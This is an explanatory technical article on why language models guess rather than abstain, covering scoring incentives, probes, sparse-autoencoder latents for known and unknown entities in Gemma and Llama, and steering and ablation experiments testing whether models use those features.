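# Internal signals of whether a language model knows an answer, and what happens when they are changed

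## Why models guess, and how their internal states are read and changed

A large language model is a program that, given some text, computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. To write an answer, it picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again. Some answers, called hallucinations, are fluent but false, or have no basis in anything the model has learned or read in its prompt. A model can also abstain, which means declining to answer for lack of knowledge or information. Researchers have found signals inside models that differ between names a model recognises and names it does not, and between questions it will get right and questions it will get wrong. They can amplify or suppress these signals while the model runs to see how its answers change.

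No well-known athlete is named Michael Batkin. When Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, is given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", its most likely next word is "golf", at 12.1%. For Michael Jordan, it is "basketball", at 72.8%. These probabilities come from a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*. The low figure for Batkin looks a lot like doubt, but some word has to come next, and the most likely one is a sport. Anthropic's model Claude instead declines to answer a question about Batkin, as Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes.

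### Why a guess is the natural output

Developers first train a model on a huge body of text, adjusting it to give high probability to the words that actually came next. In that text, sentences of the form "so-and-so plays the sport of" continue with a sport and hardly ever with an admission of ignorance, because the writer knew the answer. So when the model has no information about a name, its best prediction is to give each sport a probability that matches how often it appears in such sentences.

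One might think that the trouble lies in falsehoods in the training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that cleaning the text would not be enough. Their proof turns the model into a judge. Since a model gives every candidate statement a probability, one can sort statements into valid and invalid by checking whether that probability exceeds a threshold. Take a test set made half of valid statements and half of random errors, and let m be the share that the model missorts. Then

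rate of false output ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ is a measure of miscalibration, the gap between the probability that the model puts on statements above the threshold and the share of real text that lies there. Ordinary training pushes δ towards zero. Now consider a birthday that never occurs in the training text. Sorting the right date from a wrong one is a coin toss, so m is 1/2. There is one right date against 364 wrong ones, and the bound comes out close to 1. A calibrated model that always offers a date will nearly always offer a wrong one, which common sense would also have predicted.

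The more useful result is that, under stylised assumptions, the hallucination rate after this first stage of training is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the probability of events not yet seen from the share of events seen once. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, which appear many times. The bound doesn't explain why models have been notorious for inventing references, since books and articles are usually mentioned several times each. Kalai and colleagues suggest a different cause, that the model represents such material poorly.

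A finished chatbot does not have to hallucinate, however, because developers train models further as assistants and can teach them to decline to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain when uncertain.

Why, then, do assistants still guess? Kalai and colleagues blame the scoring. Suppose that a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the best available guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p on average and abstaining earns 0. Any p above zero favours the guess. The proof needs only a finite list of plausible answers, one of which the grader will accept, since at least one of them must then have some chance. With a penalty of L points for each wrong answer, the expected score of a guess becomes p − (1 − p)L,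 which is positive only when

p > L/(1 + L)

A penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%.

Which of two models does better on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, can depend on how the answers are scored. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and left 2.6% unanswered. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and left 63.2% unanswered. o4-mini was more accurate, but if each wrong answer loses a point, it scores about −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini about −5. When the prompt stated that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. This suggests its lower accuracy earlier was due more to guessing less often than to knowing fewer facts.

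*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that the argument is strongest for multiple choice. With four options, a blind guess scores a quarter of a point on average. With open answers, guessing helps only if the model has some signal above noise. A blind guess has a real chance of naming Batkin's sport but practically no chance of giving his passport number.

It is harder to say how far the scoring explains the behaviour of actual models. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential evaluations and found that only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. Developers very plausibly tune their models towards such scores, though the paper does not measure this. There is better evidence that incentives can make models guess less. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward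 for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

Incentives could explain why a model answers even when it has good grounds for doubt. This leaves open whether the model has anything like doubt in a form that researchers could read or change. To find out, they have to examine the numbers inside the model.

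### The residual stream, and how to read it

At each token position the model keeps a running vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream. It starts as an encoding x₀ of the token itself, and every component of every layer adds its output:

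x = x₀ + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ

The components are attention heads, which move information between token positions, and MLP sublayers, which transform information at a single position. The residual stream does no processing itself, but all layers pass information through it, so it is the obvious place to look for internal signals. For questions about names, researchers usually read it at the entity token, the last token of the name, where early layers have already combined the parts of the name.

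A direction is a vector u in this space along which some property of the input varies. If u has length 1, the dot product u·x gives the position of a state along it, called the projection. The simplest way to find a direction is to average the states for many unknown names, average the states for many known names, and subtract:

d = μ(unknown) − μ(known)

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts correspond to directions. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) distinguishes three claims within it: that a simple classifier can read a concept from the activations, that adding a direction can steer the output, and that activations are sums of such directions. One of these can hold for a given concept while another fails. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) notes that steering doesn't require the hypothesis to be true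 of every concept in every layer; an approximate or local version is often enough.

A probe is a classifier of the kind that the first claim needs. Researchers collect activations with labels attached and fit weights w and an offset b so that

P(unknown) = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b))

comes out high for unknown names and low for known ones. A successful probe shows that the information is present. Whether later layers do anything with it is another matter.

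A probe needs to be told what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It learns a large dictionary of directions dⱼ and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Each unit of the dictionary is a latent, and aⱼ is its activation. In the version used in *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), the activation is zero until the latent's input passes a learned threshold, and equals the input above it. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the number of active latents. It doesn't label the latents, so researchers work out afterwards what each one responds to. Ferrando and colleagues identified latents for known and unknown entities this way.

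To grade a probe, a latent or any other score, researchers often use AUROC, the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one:

AUROC = P(score of a positive > score of a negative)

Suppose two unknown names score 0.4 and 2.0, and two known names score −1.0 and 1.0. The unknown name scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A tied pair would count as half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC measures only ranking, so a score with a high AUROC can still lead to bad decisions at a particular cut-off. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the score of the most likely answering token with that of the most likely abstaining token, in ten models and on three sets of questions. The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811, but the answering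 token still scored higher on an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions.

### How to change it

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the residual stream while the model runs:

x ← x + αd

Ablation removes whatever lies along a direction, leaving the rest alone. For a direction u of length 1,

x ← x − (u·x)u

Both differ from setting the projection to a chosen value q, for which Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, use a rule that for a unit direction reads

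x ← x + (q − u·x)u

Setting q = 0 is ablation. Taking q from another input gives the state a value that the model produces on its own. Replacing each output matrix W with W − Wuuᵀ makes the ablation permanent, because no component can then write along u.

A two-dimensional example shows how these operations work. The states for known names average (3, 1), and those for unknown names average (1, 3). Subtracting the known average from the unknown average gives (−2, 2), and dividing by its length, 2.83, gives the unit direction u = (−0.71, 0.71). The projection onto u is −1.41 for the known average and +1.41 for the unknown average, so a probe can tell them apart by the sign of the projection.

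Steering the known average by 4 along u moves it to (0.17, 3.83), with projection 2.59, and the probe classifies it as unknown. This is well past the unknown average at (1, 3), which a push of 2.83 would have reached exactly. If unknown names have projections between, say, 0.5 and 2.3, the steered state is outside what Che and Li call the natural range, the values that a feature takes on ordinary inputs. The model's subsequent behavior may then have little to do with how it handles real unknown names. Ablation moves both averages to (2, 2), so the probe can no longer distinguish them.

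Suppose an SAE instead learns two latents in the same plane, one along each axis, both with a threshold of 2. The known average then activates only the first latent and the unknown average only the second, so the second looks like an "unknown name" latent. Steering the known average by 4 along that latent gives (3, 5), whose projection on u is 1.41, the same as a typical unknown name's. But the "known name" latent is still as active as it was before steering. Both latents are now active, which is not true of either group's average, so this edit produces a quite different state from the earlier edit with the same label.

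The plane also has too few dimensions. If the second coordinate carried some further property, such as whether the text is about sport, steering would have changed that too. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes the general problem, which is that three independent concepts cannot all be orthogonal in two dimensions, so changing one inevitably disturbs others. Real models have far more dimensions, but they also have far more to store in them. Even when a probe classifies a state as unknown, the model may not abstain, because abstaining depends on the later layers. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, notes that steering that works on average can have no effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others. Braun found steering more reliable where the two groups of examples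 were better separated along the steering direction.

### Six things that "knowing" can mean

So far we have used "known" and "unknown" without defining them. The words can refer to at least six different properties, and a signal that tracks one of them may not track the others.

Familiarity is the model's internal recognition of a name, regardless of which facts it can recall. Anthropic describes cases in which Claude recognises a name, has no other information about the person, and makes up an answer. A model can also fail to recall facts it has stored when a prompt uses a rare alias. Che and Li compare prompts that refer to the same entity by its common name or by a rare alias, and the common name leads to better answers even though the prompts ask for the same facts.

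It is hard to define when a model knows a fact. Ferrando and colleagues count an entity as known if the model gets at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it gets all of them wrong. They discard everything in between, such as a film whose director the model can name but no other attribute on the list. They also acknowledge that a model may guess an attribute correctly without knowing the entity, or know the entity but miss the attributes tested.

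A model's uncertainty among answers is how widely it spreads probability across them. *Why language models hallucinate*, the preprint behind OpenAI's summary of the same name, reports that a model asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday gave three different wrong dates, though it was told to answer only if it knew. Answers can also vary when all of them are right, as when a model is asked to name any city in France. Different wordings of one answer also look like spread, so semantic entropy groups answers by meaning.

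Whether an answer is correct depends partly on the world outside the model. If a model correctly names a country's head of government and that government then falls, the answer becomes wrong even though nothing inside the model has changed. Good calibration, which means that confidence matches the actual share of correct answers, does not guarantee correctness. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that is perfectly calibrated because it is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence.

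Whether a question is unanswerable depends on the question, not on what the model knows. Nguyen and colleagues list several kinds of unanswerable question, including those with unknown futures, false premises, missing context or underspecified wording. Questions about invented people are a difficult case because the model may be unable to tell them from questions about obscure real people. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist. That question rests on a false premise, whereas a question about an obscure real player would have an answer that the model doesn't know. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that behaviour on non-existent concepts is a reliable proxy for behaviour on rare real ones.

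Abstaining is a behavior in the model's output. Che and Li define it as any response that gives no substantive answer because it expresses uncertainty, claims inability, declines, or rejects the entity or premise. Refusing a harmful request is a separate behavior, and hedging alone does not count as abstaining. For example, when Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT what "PGGB" stands for, it said the letters can mean different things depending on context but then made up an expansion, so it still gave an answer. Models also do not reliably abstain when a question is unanswerable. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) deleted information needed to solve language puzzles, and abstention did not track the deletions, even in the model that abstained most.

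The hypothetical cases below separate the six. Every pair of columns disagrees in at least one row.

| Case | Name recognised | Fact held | One answer dominates | Output correct | Question answerable | Model answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar researcher, invented paper title | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Obscure real athlete, lucky guess at the sport | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
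| Familiar film, right director stored, model wavers and declines | yes | yes | no | no output to grade | yes | no |
| Year of Einstein's second Nobel Prize (Einstein won one) | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Famous singer under a rare alias | no | yes | no | no output to grade | yes | no |

Most ordinary questions are far less useful for telling these properties apart, because a famous name usually comes with stored facts, a dominant answer and a correct output, while an obscure one usually has none of these. A direction fitted to separate famous from obscure names could therefore be tracking any of the first four columns, and we could not tell which from its AUROC on more names of the same sort.

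## Features that mark an entity as known or unknown

Ferrando and colleagues sorted names by how well the model could complete sentences about them. Sorting by fame is easier, but it mixes up recognition with everything that usually comes with it. They then searched a few hundred thousand SAE latents for ones that respond to one group and not the other, and amplified or removed those that best separated the groups to see how the model's answers changed. Several later papers reuse or test these latents.

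All the models in the study are small and date from 2024. They are Google's Gemma 2 with about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The best models of late 2026 are much more capable and may not work the same way.

### Sorting the names

The names come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, which also supplied the right answers.

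| Type | Entities | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball players | 7,487 | birthplace, birth date, teams |
| Films | 10,895 | director, screenwriter, release date, genre, duration, cast |
| Cities | 7,904 | country, population, elevation, coordinates |
| Songs | 8,448 | artist, album, publication year, genre |

Ferrando and colleagues gave the model an unfinished sentence for each attribute, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". A program compared the continuation with Wikidata, allowing for small differences in spelling. The researchers labelled an entity known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got none right. They used half of the labelled entities to choose latents, a tenth to tune settings and the rest for testing.

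Since the labels come from the model's own answers, the same film can be known for the 9B model and unknown for the 2B model. The labels also depend on how easy the attributes are to guess. A model might guess a city's country from the spelling of its name, and one right guess removes that city from the unknown group. Films have six attributes and players have three, so a model has more chances to guess right about a film. The unknown group therefore probably favors names that contain few clues, and the two groups may differ in more than what the model knows about them.

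*Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same kind of latents in a method for making models forget things. Its unknown group consists of synthetic names, such as "Jaime Vasquez", which avoids having to test what the model knows. However, many real people have that name.

### Scoring the latents

For each layer, Ferrando and colleagues ran the residual stream at the entity token through that layer's SAE and noted which latents fired (had an activation above zero). They used SAEs trained by others. Those for Gemma came from *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection that covers every layer, and those for Llama came from a similar collection, *Llama Scope* (2024).

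Each latent then gets a separation score:

s = (share of unknown entities on which it fires) − (share of known entities on which it fires)

A latent that fires on every unknown entity and no known one scores 1, and a latent that fires equally often on both kinds scores 0. Swapping the two shares gives the score for finding latents that mark known entities. The score doesn't depend on how strongly a latent fires. Used as an on/off test, a latent with score s has an AUROC of (1 + s)/2, so a score of 0.5 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.75.

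A latent might score well on one type of name for an irrelevant reason, such as responding to unusual surnames. To avoid choosing such a latent, Ferrando and colleagues computed each latent's score separately for players, films, cities and songs, then picked the latent whose lowest score was highest. The following example uses made-up counts for 200 known and 200 unknown names of each type.

| Type | Latent A fires on (unknown / known) | Score of A | Latent B fires on (unknown / known) | Score of B |
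|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 190 / 10 | 0.90 | 130 / 20 | 0.55 |
| Films | 180 / 20 | 0.80 | 140 / 30 | 0.55 |
| Cities | 60 / 40 | 0.10 | 120 / 20 | 0.50 |
| Songs | 170 / 30 | 0.70 | 136 / 24 | 0.56 |
| Lowest | | 0.10 | | 0.50 |

Latent A has the higher average, about 0.63 against 0.54, but it is almost useless on cities, so the rule picks B. This makes sense if the goal is a general signal of recognition, though the rule may miss latents that are very good at a single type of entity.

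Another filter removes latents that fire on more than 2% of random tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text. Without it, a latent that responds to any rare string of letters could rank highest as a marker of unknown entities, because obscure names contain many rare strings.

In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the best scores rise through the early layers, peak around layer 9 and then level off. The latents that work across all four entity types are also in the middle layers. Ferrando and colleagues take this as a sign that early layers hold narrower, less reliable latents and that more general ones appear later. This is plausible because a model has to combine the parts of a full name before it can recognise it, and "Michael" alone could refer to many people. Che and Li identify the top latents in this model as latent 7957 of layer 13 for known entities and latent 11898 of layer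 15 for unknown ones. The top latents in the other two models are also around the middle, in layers 22 and 21 of 42 for Gemma 2 9B and layers 13 and 15 of 32 for Llama.

The known latent fires on LeBron James, San Francisco, *12 Angry Men* and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". The unknown latent fires on Wilson Brown, the city of Anthon, "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". It also fires on the misspelling "Michael Joordan", although most people would know who was meant and the model may well have the facts about Jordan stored. This example looks more like a failure to recognise the name than a lack of facts.

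### What else could the latents be tracking?

The labels are based on sentences about specific attributes, so Ferrando and colleagues also tested names the models could hardly have learned anything about. They used 283 songs released after August 2024, which they give as the knowledge cutoff. The first two columns of figures below are theirs. The last is calculated from them by subtraction, because the two latents together cannot cover more songs than the sum of their rates.

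| Model | Known latent fires | Unknown latent fires | Neither fires (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6% | 53% | 41% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 55% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4% | 76% | 10.6% |

The difference is in the expected direction in all three models, but in both Gemma models the unknown latent does not fire on nearly half of the songs. Some of these titles probably match older songs or are ordinary phrases, and Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge possible overlap with the training text. Whatever the cause, the unknown latent's failure to fire is poor evidence that the model knows a song. On many titles neither latent fires, so the two are not opposite ends of a single scale.

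Ferrando and colleagues conclude that the predictability of the text alone cannot explain the latents. The second half of an obscure name is harder to predict than "Men" after "12 Angry", so a latent that responded to surprising tokens would look like one for unknown entities even if it had nothing to do with knowledge. To test this, they compared each latent's activation with the probability the model had given to the current token, using a large sample of web text. The correlations were tiny, between −0.000 and 0.067 across the three models.

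This is less convincing than it looks, at least for the known latent. In Gemma 2 2B that latent fires on only 0.6% of tokens, and something so rare cannot correlate strongly with a quantity that varies across all tokens. For a latent that is simply on or off and fires on a share p of tokens, the correlation is

r = g × √(p(1 − p))

where g is the gap in average token probability between the tokens on which it fires and the rest, in standard deviations. With p = 0.006, a gap of a full standard deviation gives a correlation of only about 0.08. The reported 0.067 corresponds to a gap of nearly 0.9. Real latents vary in strength, so this is a rough calculation, but it suggests that the known latent does fire on unusually predictable tokens. That is also what we would expect of a true recognition signal, since the end of a familiar name is easy to predict from its beginning, so the test does little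 to tell the two explanations apart. The case is better for the unknown latent in the same model, whose correlation is zero to three decimal places. Even there, Ferrando and colleagues report that the tokens on which unknown latents fire tend to be somewhat less predictable than average.

### Adding the latents to a chat model

To test whether the latents can also affect abstention, Ferrando and colleagues used the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which Google had trained further to follow instructions and, in some cases, to decline to answer. They rewrote the unfinished sentences as questions, such as "Who directed the movie 12 Angry Men?", and sampled 100 about unknown entities. They steered at the entity token and at the tokens that close the user's message. To count abstentions, which they call knowledge refusals, they searched the responses for stock phrases, such as a statement that the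 model has no access to real-time information.

The model abstained on some questions of each type without steering, and on almost all of them when the unknown latent was added. The same intervention works on famous names. When asked where LeBron James was born, the model normally answers Akron, Ohio. Ferrando and colleagues show that the steered model instead replies that it can't provide real-time information, "including personal details like birthplaces". A birthplace isn't real-time information, so the model seems to have learned this phrase as a standard way to decline, and steering brings it out whether or not it fits.

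Searching for stock phrases can overcount abstentions, because a response may include such a phrase and then answer anyway. When Che and Li repeated the steering on 400 questions, a phrase search gave an abstention rate of 92.3%. Grading the same responses by their content gave 79.0%, so the effect is still large.

Adding the known latent had a much smaller effect, lowering abstention only slightly across the sample. Some individual changes were striking, though. For example, the model normally declines to give a birth date for the invented player Wilson Brown, but with the known latent added, it described him as a professional baseball player born on August 1, 1994.

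These interventions are very strong. Ferrando and colleagues used a coefficient α between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the residual stream vector. If the added vector is at right angles to the original state, the result is about 2.2 times as long and points about 63 degrees away from the original. Later layers rescale each state to a standard length before processing it, so everything else in the state reaches them at about 45% of its usual strength. A change this large could plausibly disturb the model whatever its direction, so they also steered with ten random latents at the same layer and strength for comparison. The paper plots the average abstention rate for these random latents but does not discuss it.

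They also tried several steering strengths on a question about the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to the model. Without steering, the model answers Berlin, and at 100 it still gives a location, Germany. At 200 and 300 it responds that it has no access to real-time information, and at 400 that it found nothing about him. At 500, well inside the range used in the main test, it calls him a professional soccer player. At 600 it again declines to answer. From 700 upwards, stray characters start to appear, and the model requests the correct spelling or replaces the name with "Leo Barnhart". One question is weak evidence, but abstention clearly does not rise steadily with steering strength.

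Che and Li later found that setting the unknown latent to a value it takes on ordinary inputs barely changed abstention.

### Removing the unknown direction

In a second test, Ferrando and colleagues edited the model's weights to permanently ablate the unknown latent's direction, and abstention fell substantially. This seems better evidence than the first test that the direction matters to the unmodified model, because it removes something from the model instead of adding a larger value than the model would ever produce.

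The edit is an imprecise test, however, because it removes the direction at every layer and token position, while the experimenters found the latent at one layer and at the last token of names. If another process uses the same direction elsewhere, the edit disrupts that process too. The result shows that abstention depends on something along this direction somewhere in the model, but not that it depends on the recognition of names at layer 15.

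The edit also doesn't make the model more useful, because most of the extra answers are presumably false. The questions are about entities for which the model had got every tested attribute wrong.

The results in the larger models are similar but weaker. Llama already abstained on most questions about unknown entities, which left little room for an increase, so Ferrando and colleagues also tested it on questions about known entities. Adding its unknown latent raised abstention, and removing the direction from the weights lowered it. Adding its known latent did not lower abstention, and the fall in Gemma 2 2B was slight, so the evidence for the known latent is rather thin. The paper's abstract describes directions that can make a model refuse or hallucinate, but the evidence for refusal is much stronger than the evidence for hallucination.

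### How an "unknown" signal might block recall

Why would adding one direction at a name change what the model says several words later? To find out, Ferrando and colleagues first traced how the model retrieves a fact, using a method called activation patching. They ran the model on a sentence about a known player, such as "LeBron James joined the", and on the same sentence about an unknown one. The known name leads to "Lakers", the unknown one to, say, "Warriors". They then copied a single internal state from the first run into the second and let the second run continue. The measure of success is

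recovery = (L − W in the patched run) / (L − W in the run with the known name)

where L and W are the model's scores for "Lakers" and "Warriors" before it converts them into probabilities. A recovery of 1 means that the copied state was enough to restore the original preference.

They did this for states at many layers and positions and found two stages, similar to those earlier researchers had found in other models. Early attention heads gather the parts of the name into its last token. Later heads, which the paper calls attribute extraction heads, attend to that token and move facts about the entity to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word. Two such heads in Gemma 2 2B are head 5 of layer 18 and head 3 of layer 20. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, the first promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors" and the second "NBA" and "basketball". For the song "Boombastic",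 both promote words such as "Jamaican" and "reggae". The promoted words don't always fit this well. For the German city of Detmold, the first head promotes "Westfalen", but also "Lancaster" and "Volkswagen".

A head decides where to look by comparing a query vector q from the current position with a key vector k from every earlier position. Up to a scaling factor in the exponent, the share of attention that goes to the name is

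a = e^(q·k) / Σ e^(q·kᵢ)

where the sum runs over all positions that the head can look at. The key for the name comes from the residual stream at the name. Adding a direction there changes k, and if this makes q·k smaller, the head looks less at the name and copies less information from it. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the recognition latents act in this way.

Their measurements fit the idea quite well. The two extraction heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown latent at the name reduces this attention, even for known names, and adding the known latent increases it. To check that these effects were specific to the chosen latents, they compared each top-ranked latent with ten random latents on 100 prompts. The known latent raised average attention significantly more than all ten random ones in both Gemma models, and more than seven of the ten in Llama.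 The unknown latent lowered it significantly more than nine of the ten in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but only one of the ten in Gemma 2 9B. In that model, the second-ranked unknown latent lowered it significantly more than nine, so the selection rule may have ranked the wrong latent first.

These attention tests used much weaker steering than the abstention tests, with a coefficient of 100 for Gemma and 20 for Llama. This makes them more credible in one way, but it also means the paper measured the two effects under different conditions. At a coefficient of 100, the model still placed Leo Barnhorst in Germany, so steering strong enough to shift attention doesn't necessarily make the model abstain.

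If the later heads fail to fetch any facts about LeBron James, the steered model lacks the information to name his birthplace. But a model without information naturally produces a plausible guess, so reduced attention doesn't explain why the model declines to answer instead of naming some other city. Some later part of the model has to respond to the unknown signal, or to the missing facts, by starting a refusal. Ferrando and colleagues did not trace this step.

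Using the known latent to increase a head's attention to "Wilson Brown" cannot retrieve facts that the model never learned. At best, the head copies vague associations with the words "Wilson" and "Brown", and the model builds a biography from those. This is a guess, though it would fit the invented birthday. The paper's abstract calls this part of the work "an initial exploration", which seems fairer than "compelling evidence" in its main text.

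### Asking the model whether it knows a name

Abstaining expresses ignorance indirectly. Ferrando and colleagues also asked the model directly, with a prompt of the form "Are you sure you know the movie 20 Angry Men? Answer yes or no." They subtracted the model's score for "No" from its score for "Yes", using the scores the model later turns into probabilities. If the difference is D, "Yes" is e^D times as likely as "No", so a difference of 2 makes "Yes" about seven times as likely.

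Without steering, the difference was positive even for unknown entities, meaning that the model tended to answer that it knew entities about which it had got every question wrong. Adding the unknown latent to prompts about known entities reduced the difference, and adding the known latent to prompts about unknown entities increased it. Ferrando and colleagues ran the same test with a random latent for comparison. They describe the effect of the known latent as slight, and they found a similar pattern in Gemma 2 9B.

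The direction of the change supports the idea that the latents are related to recognition in general, since the model can answer a yes/no question without retrieving any attribute. Without steering, the model often answers "Yes" when asked whether it knows an unknown name, even though it has a latent that fires on many such names. Whatever the latent contributes to the answer, it is not enough to overcome the model's general tendency to answer "Yes".

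The abstract of the first version, from November 2024, said the results suggest that models "can have self-knowledge". The published paper changed "can" to "might", and it also cautions that this kind of awareness may be specific to recalling facts and need not imply any other kind. The more cautious wording seems right, because a signal that a name is unfamiliar reflects the model's past training and so is about the model only in a thin sense. A spell checker also marks words that are missing from its dictionary, and few people would credit it with self-knowledge. The same paper describes a separate latent that helps predict wrong answers, which is somewhat closer to an estimate of the model's own ability.

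### From the base model to the chat model

The SAEs were trained on the base versions of Gemma and Llama, before any training as an assistant, and Ferrando and colleagues chose the latents using the base models' completions. The most surprising part of the result may be that the latents' directions still affected abstention in the chat models, which learned to decline only in later training.

This can work partly because further training leaves most of the model's internal representation in place. *Gemma Scope* tests this by reconstructing the chat version of Gemma 2 9B's activations on 1,024 responses, using SAEs trained on the base model and SAEs trained on the chat model. The chat model's predictions get worse when it runs on the reconstructed activations, but the base model's SAEs worsen them only slightly more than the chat model's SAEs do.

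*Llama Scope* reports a similar result for Llama 3.1 8B. Reconstruction with one SAE at layer 15 raises the prediction loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) by 0.162 in the base model and 0.090 in the chat model. The SAE was trained only on the base model, so it would be odd if it fitted the chat model better. *Llama Scope* suggests that the chat tasks are less sensitive to small errors.

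*DLM-Scope* (2026) tested SAEs on Dream-7B, a language model that fills in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. SAEs from the base version also worked in the instruction-trained version at layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, but not at layer 27, the deepest. Instruction training seems to change the last layers most. The entity latents in Gemma and Llama are around the middle layers, so one would expect them to survive this training.

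So a direction that stands for "unfamiliar name" in the base model probably stands for roughly the same thing in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues also suggest that chat training repurposes an existing mechanism. On this account, the base model already distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar names because doing so helps it predict text. When developers then train it on examples in which an assistant declines to answer, connecting the existing signal to the new behaviour is easier than building a new detector.

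The fall in abstention after removing the direction from the weights supports this idea, because deleting a direction found in the base model should have done little if chat training had built an entirely separate detector. But good reconstruction by itself shows only that the two models encode things in similar ways, not that the chat model uses this particular latent when it decides whether to answer. Anthropic later traced a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger commercial model, in which signals for familiar names suppress a default tendency to decline. That fits the same general account, though the abstention tests on Gemma and Llama give much clearer support to the unknown latent than to the known one.

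## Does the model use these features, or do they only steer it?

Two experimental results support the claim that Gemma relies on its recognition latents when it abstains without any intervention, but they do not prove it. The unknown latent fires mostly on names about which the model can recall little or nothing, and amplifying that latent makes the model abstain far more often. Both results could be right and the claim still false, because amplifying the latent could cause abstention through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

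Ferrando and colleagues also steered the model so strongly that it may have reacted to feature values that never occur on ordinary questions. In October 2026, Che and Li tested the third step with values that do occur on ordinary inputs.

### Four claims and three tests

Che and Li separate four claims that researchers may make about a feature.

| Claim | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Association | The feature differs between two kinds of input | Separation on new inputs |
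| Control | Changing the feature changes the behaviour | Steering, with a record of the value reached |
| Sufficiency | The feature's ordinary values are enough to produce the behaviour | Installation |
| Use | The model's own behaviour depends on the feature | Removal and downstream rescue |

Steering studies usually establish the first two. For the other two, Che and Li pair a question about an unknown entity with a question of the same form about a known one. Let A(U, u) be the share of unknown-entity questions on which the model abstains, with the feature at its usual value u for each question. A(K, k) is the same for the known entities. The natural difference in abstention is

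Δ = A(U, u) − A(K, k)

Installation copies the feature's value from the unknown-entity question into the known-entity question. Removal copies it the other way:

installation = [A(K, u) − A(K, k)] / Δ

removal = [A(U, u) − A(U, k)] / Δ

Downstream rescue takes two edits. The first acts at an earlier layer and makes an unknown name look more like a known one, which lowers abstention to some rate E. The second restores the feature to its original value at a later layer while the first edit stays in place, which brings abstention to a rate R. Then

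rescue = (R − E) / [A(U, u) − E]

A fraction of 1 means the feature accounts for the whole effect, and 0 means it accounts for none. Che and Li take the installation fraction as the measure of sufficiency and the larger of the other two fractions as the measure of use.

For example, in their test of Llama 3.1 8B, the feature is a direction, the difference between the average states for unknown and known names at layer 15. Out of 400 pairs, Llama abstained on 120 questions about known entities and 299 about unknown ones, a difference of 179. Installation raised abstentions on known entities from 120 to 280, which is 160/179 of the difference, or 0.89. Removal lowered abstentions on unknown entities from 299 to 287, which is 12/179, or 0.07. In the rescue test, the earlier edit lowered abstentions on unknown entities from 299 to 249, and restoring the direction raised them to 262, recovering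 13/50 of the drop, or 0.26.

By Che and Li's rule, the direction's use strength is therefore 0.26, almost four times the removal fraction. The numerators are nearly equal, at 13 and 12 questions, but the use strength is divided by the 50 abstentions that the earlier edit eliminated, and the removal fraction by 179. So 0.26 does not mean that the direction accounts for a quarter of Llama's tendency to abstain on unknown names.

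### The published latents at ordinary values

Che and Li applied the tests to latents 7957 and 11898 in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, and the results supported both association and control. On 800 held-out entities, the known latent separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.874 and the unknown latent with 0.745. Steering with the unknown latent at a coefficient of 400 raised abstentions from 132 to 316 out of 400 questions, or by 46.0 percentage points (95% interval 40.5 to 51.5). The model switched from answering to abstaining on 197 questions and from abstaining to answering on 13.

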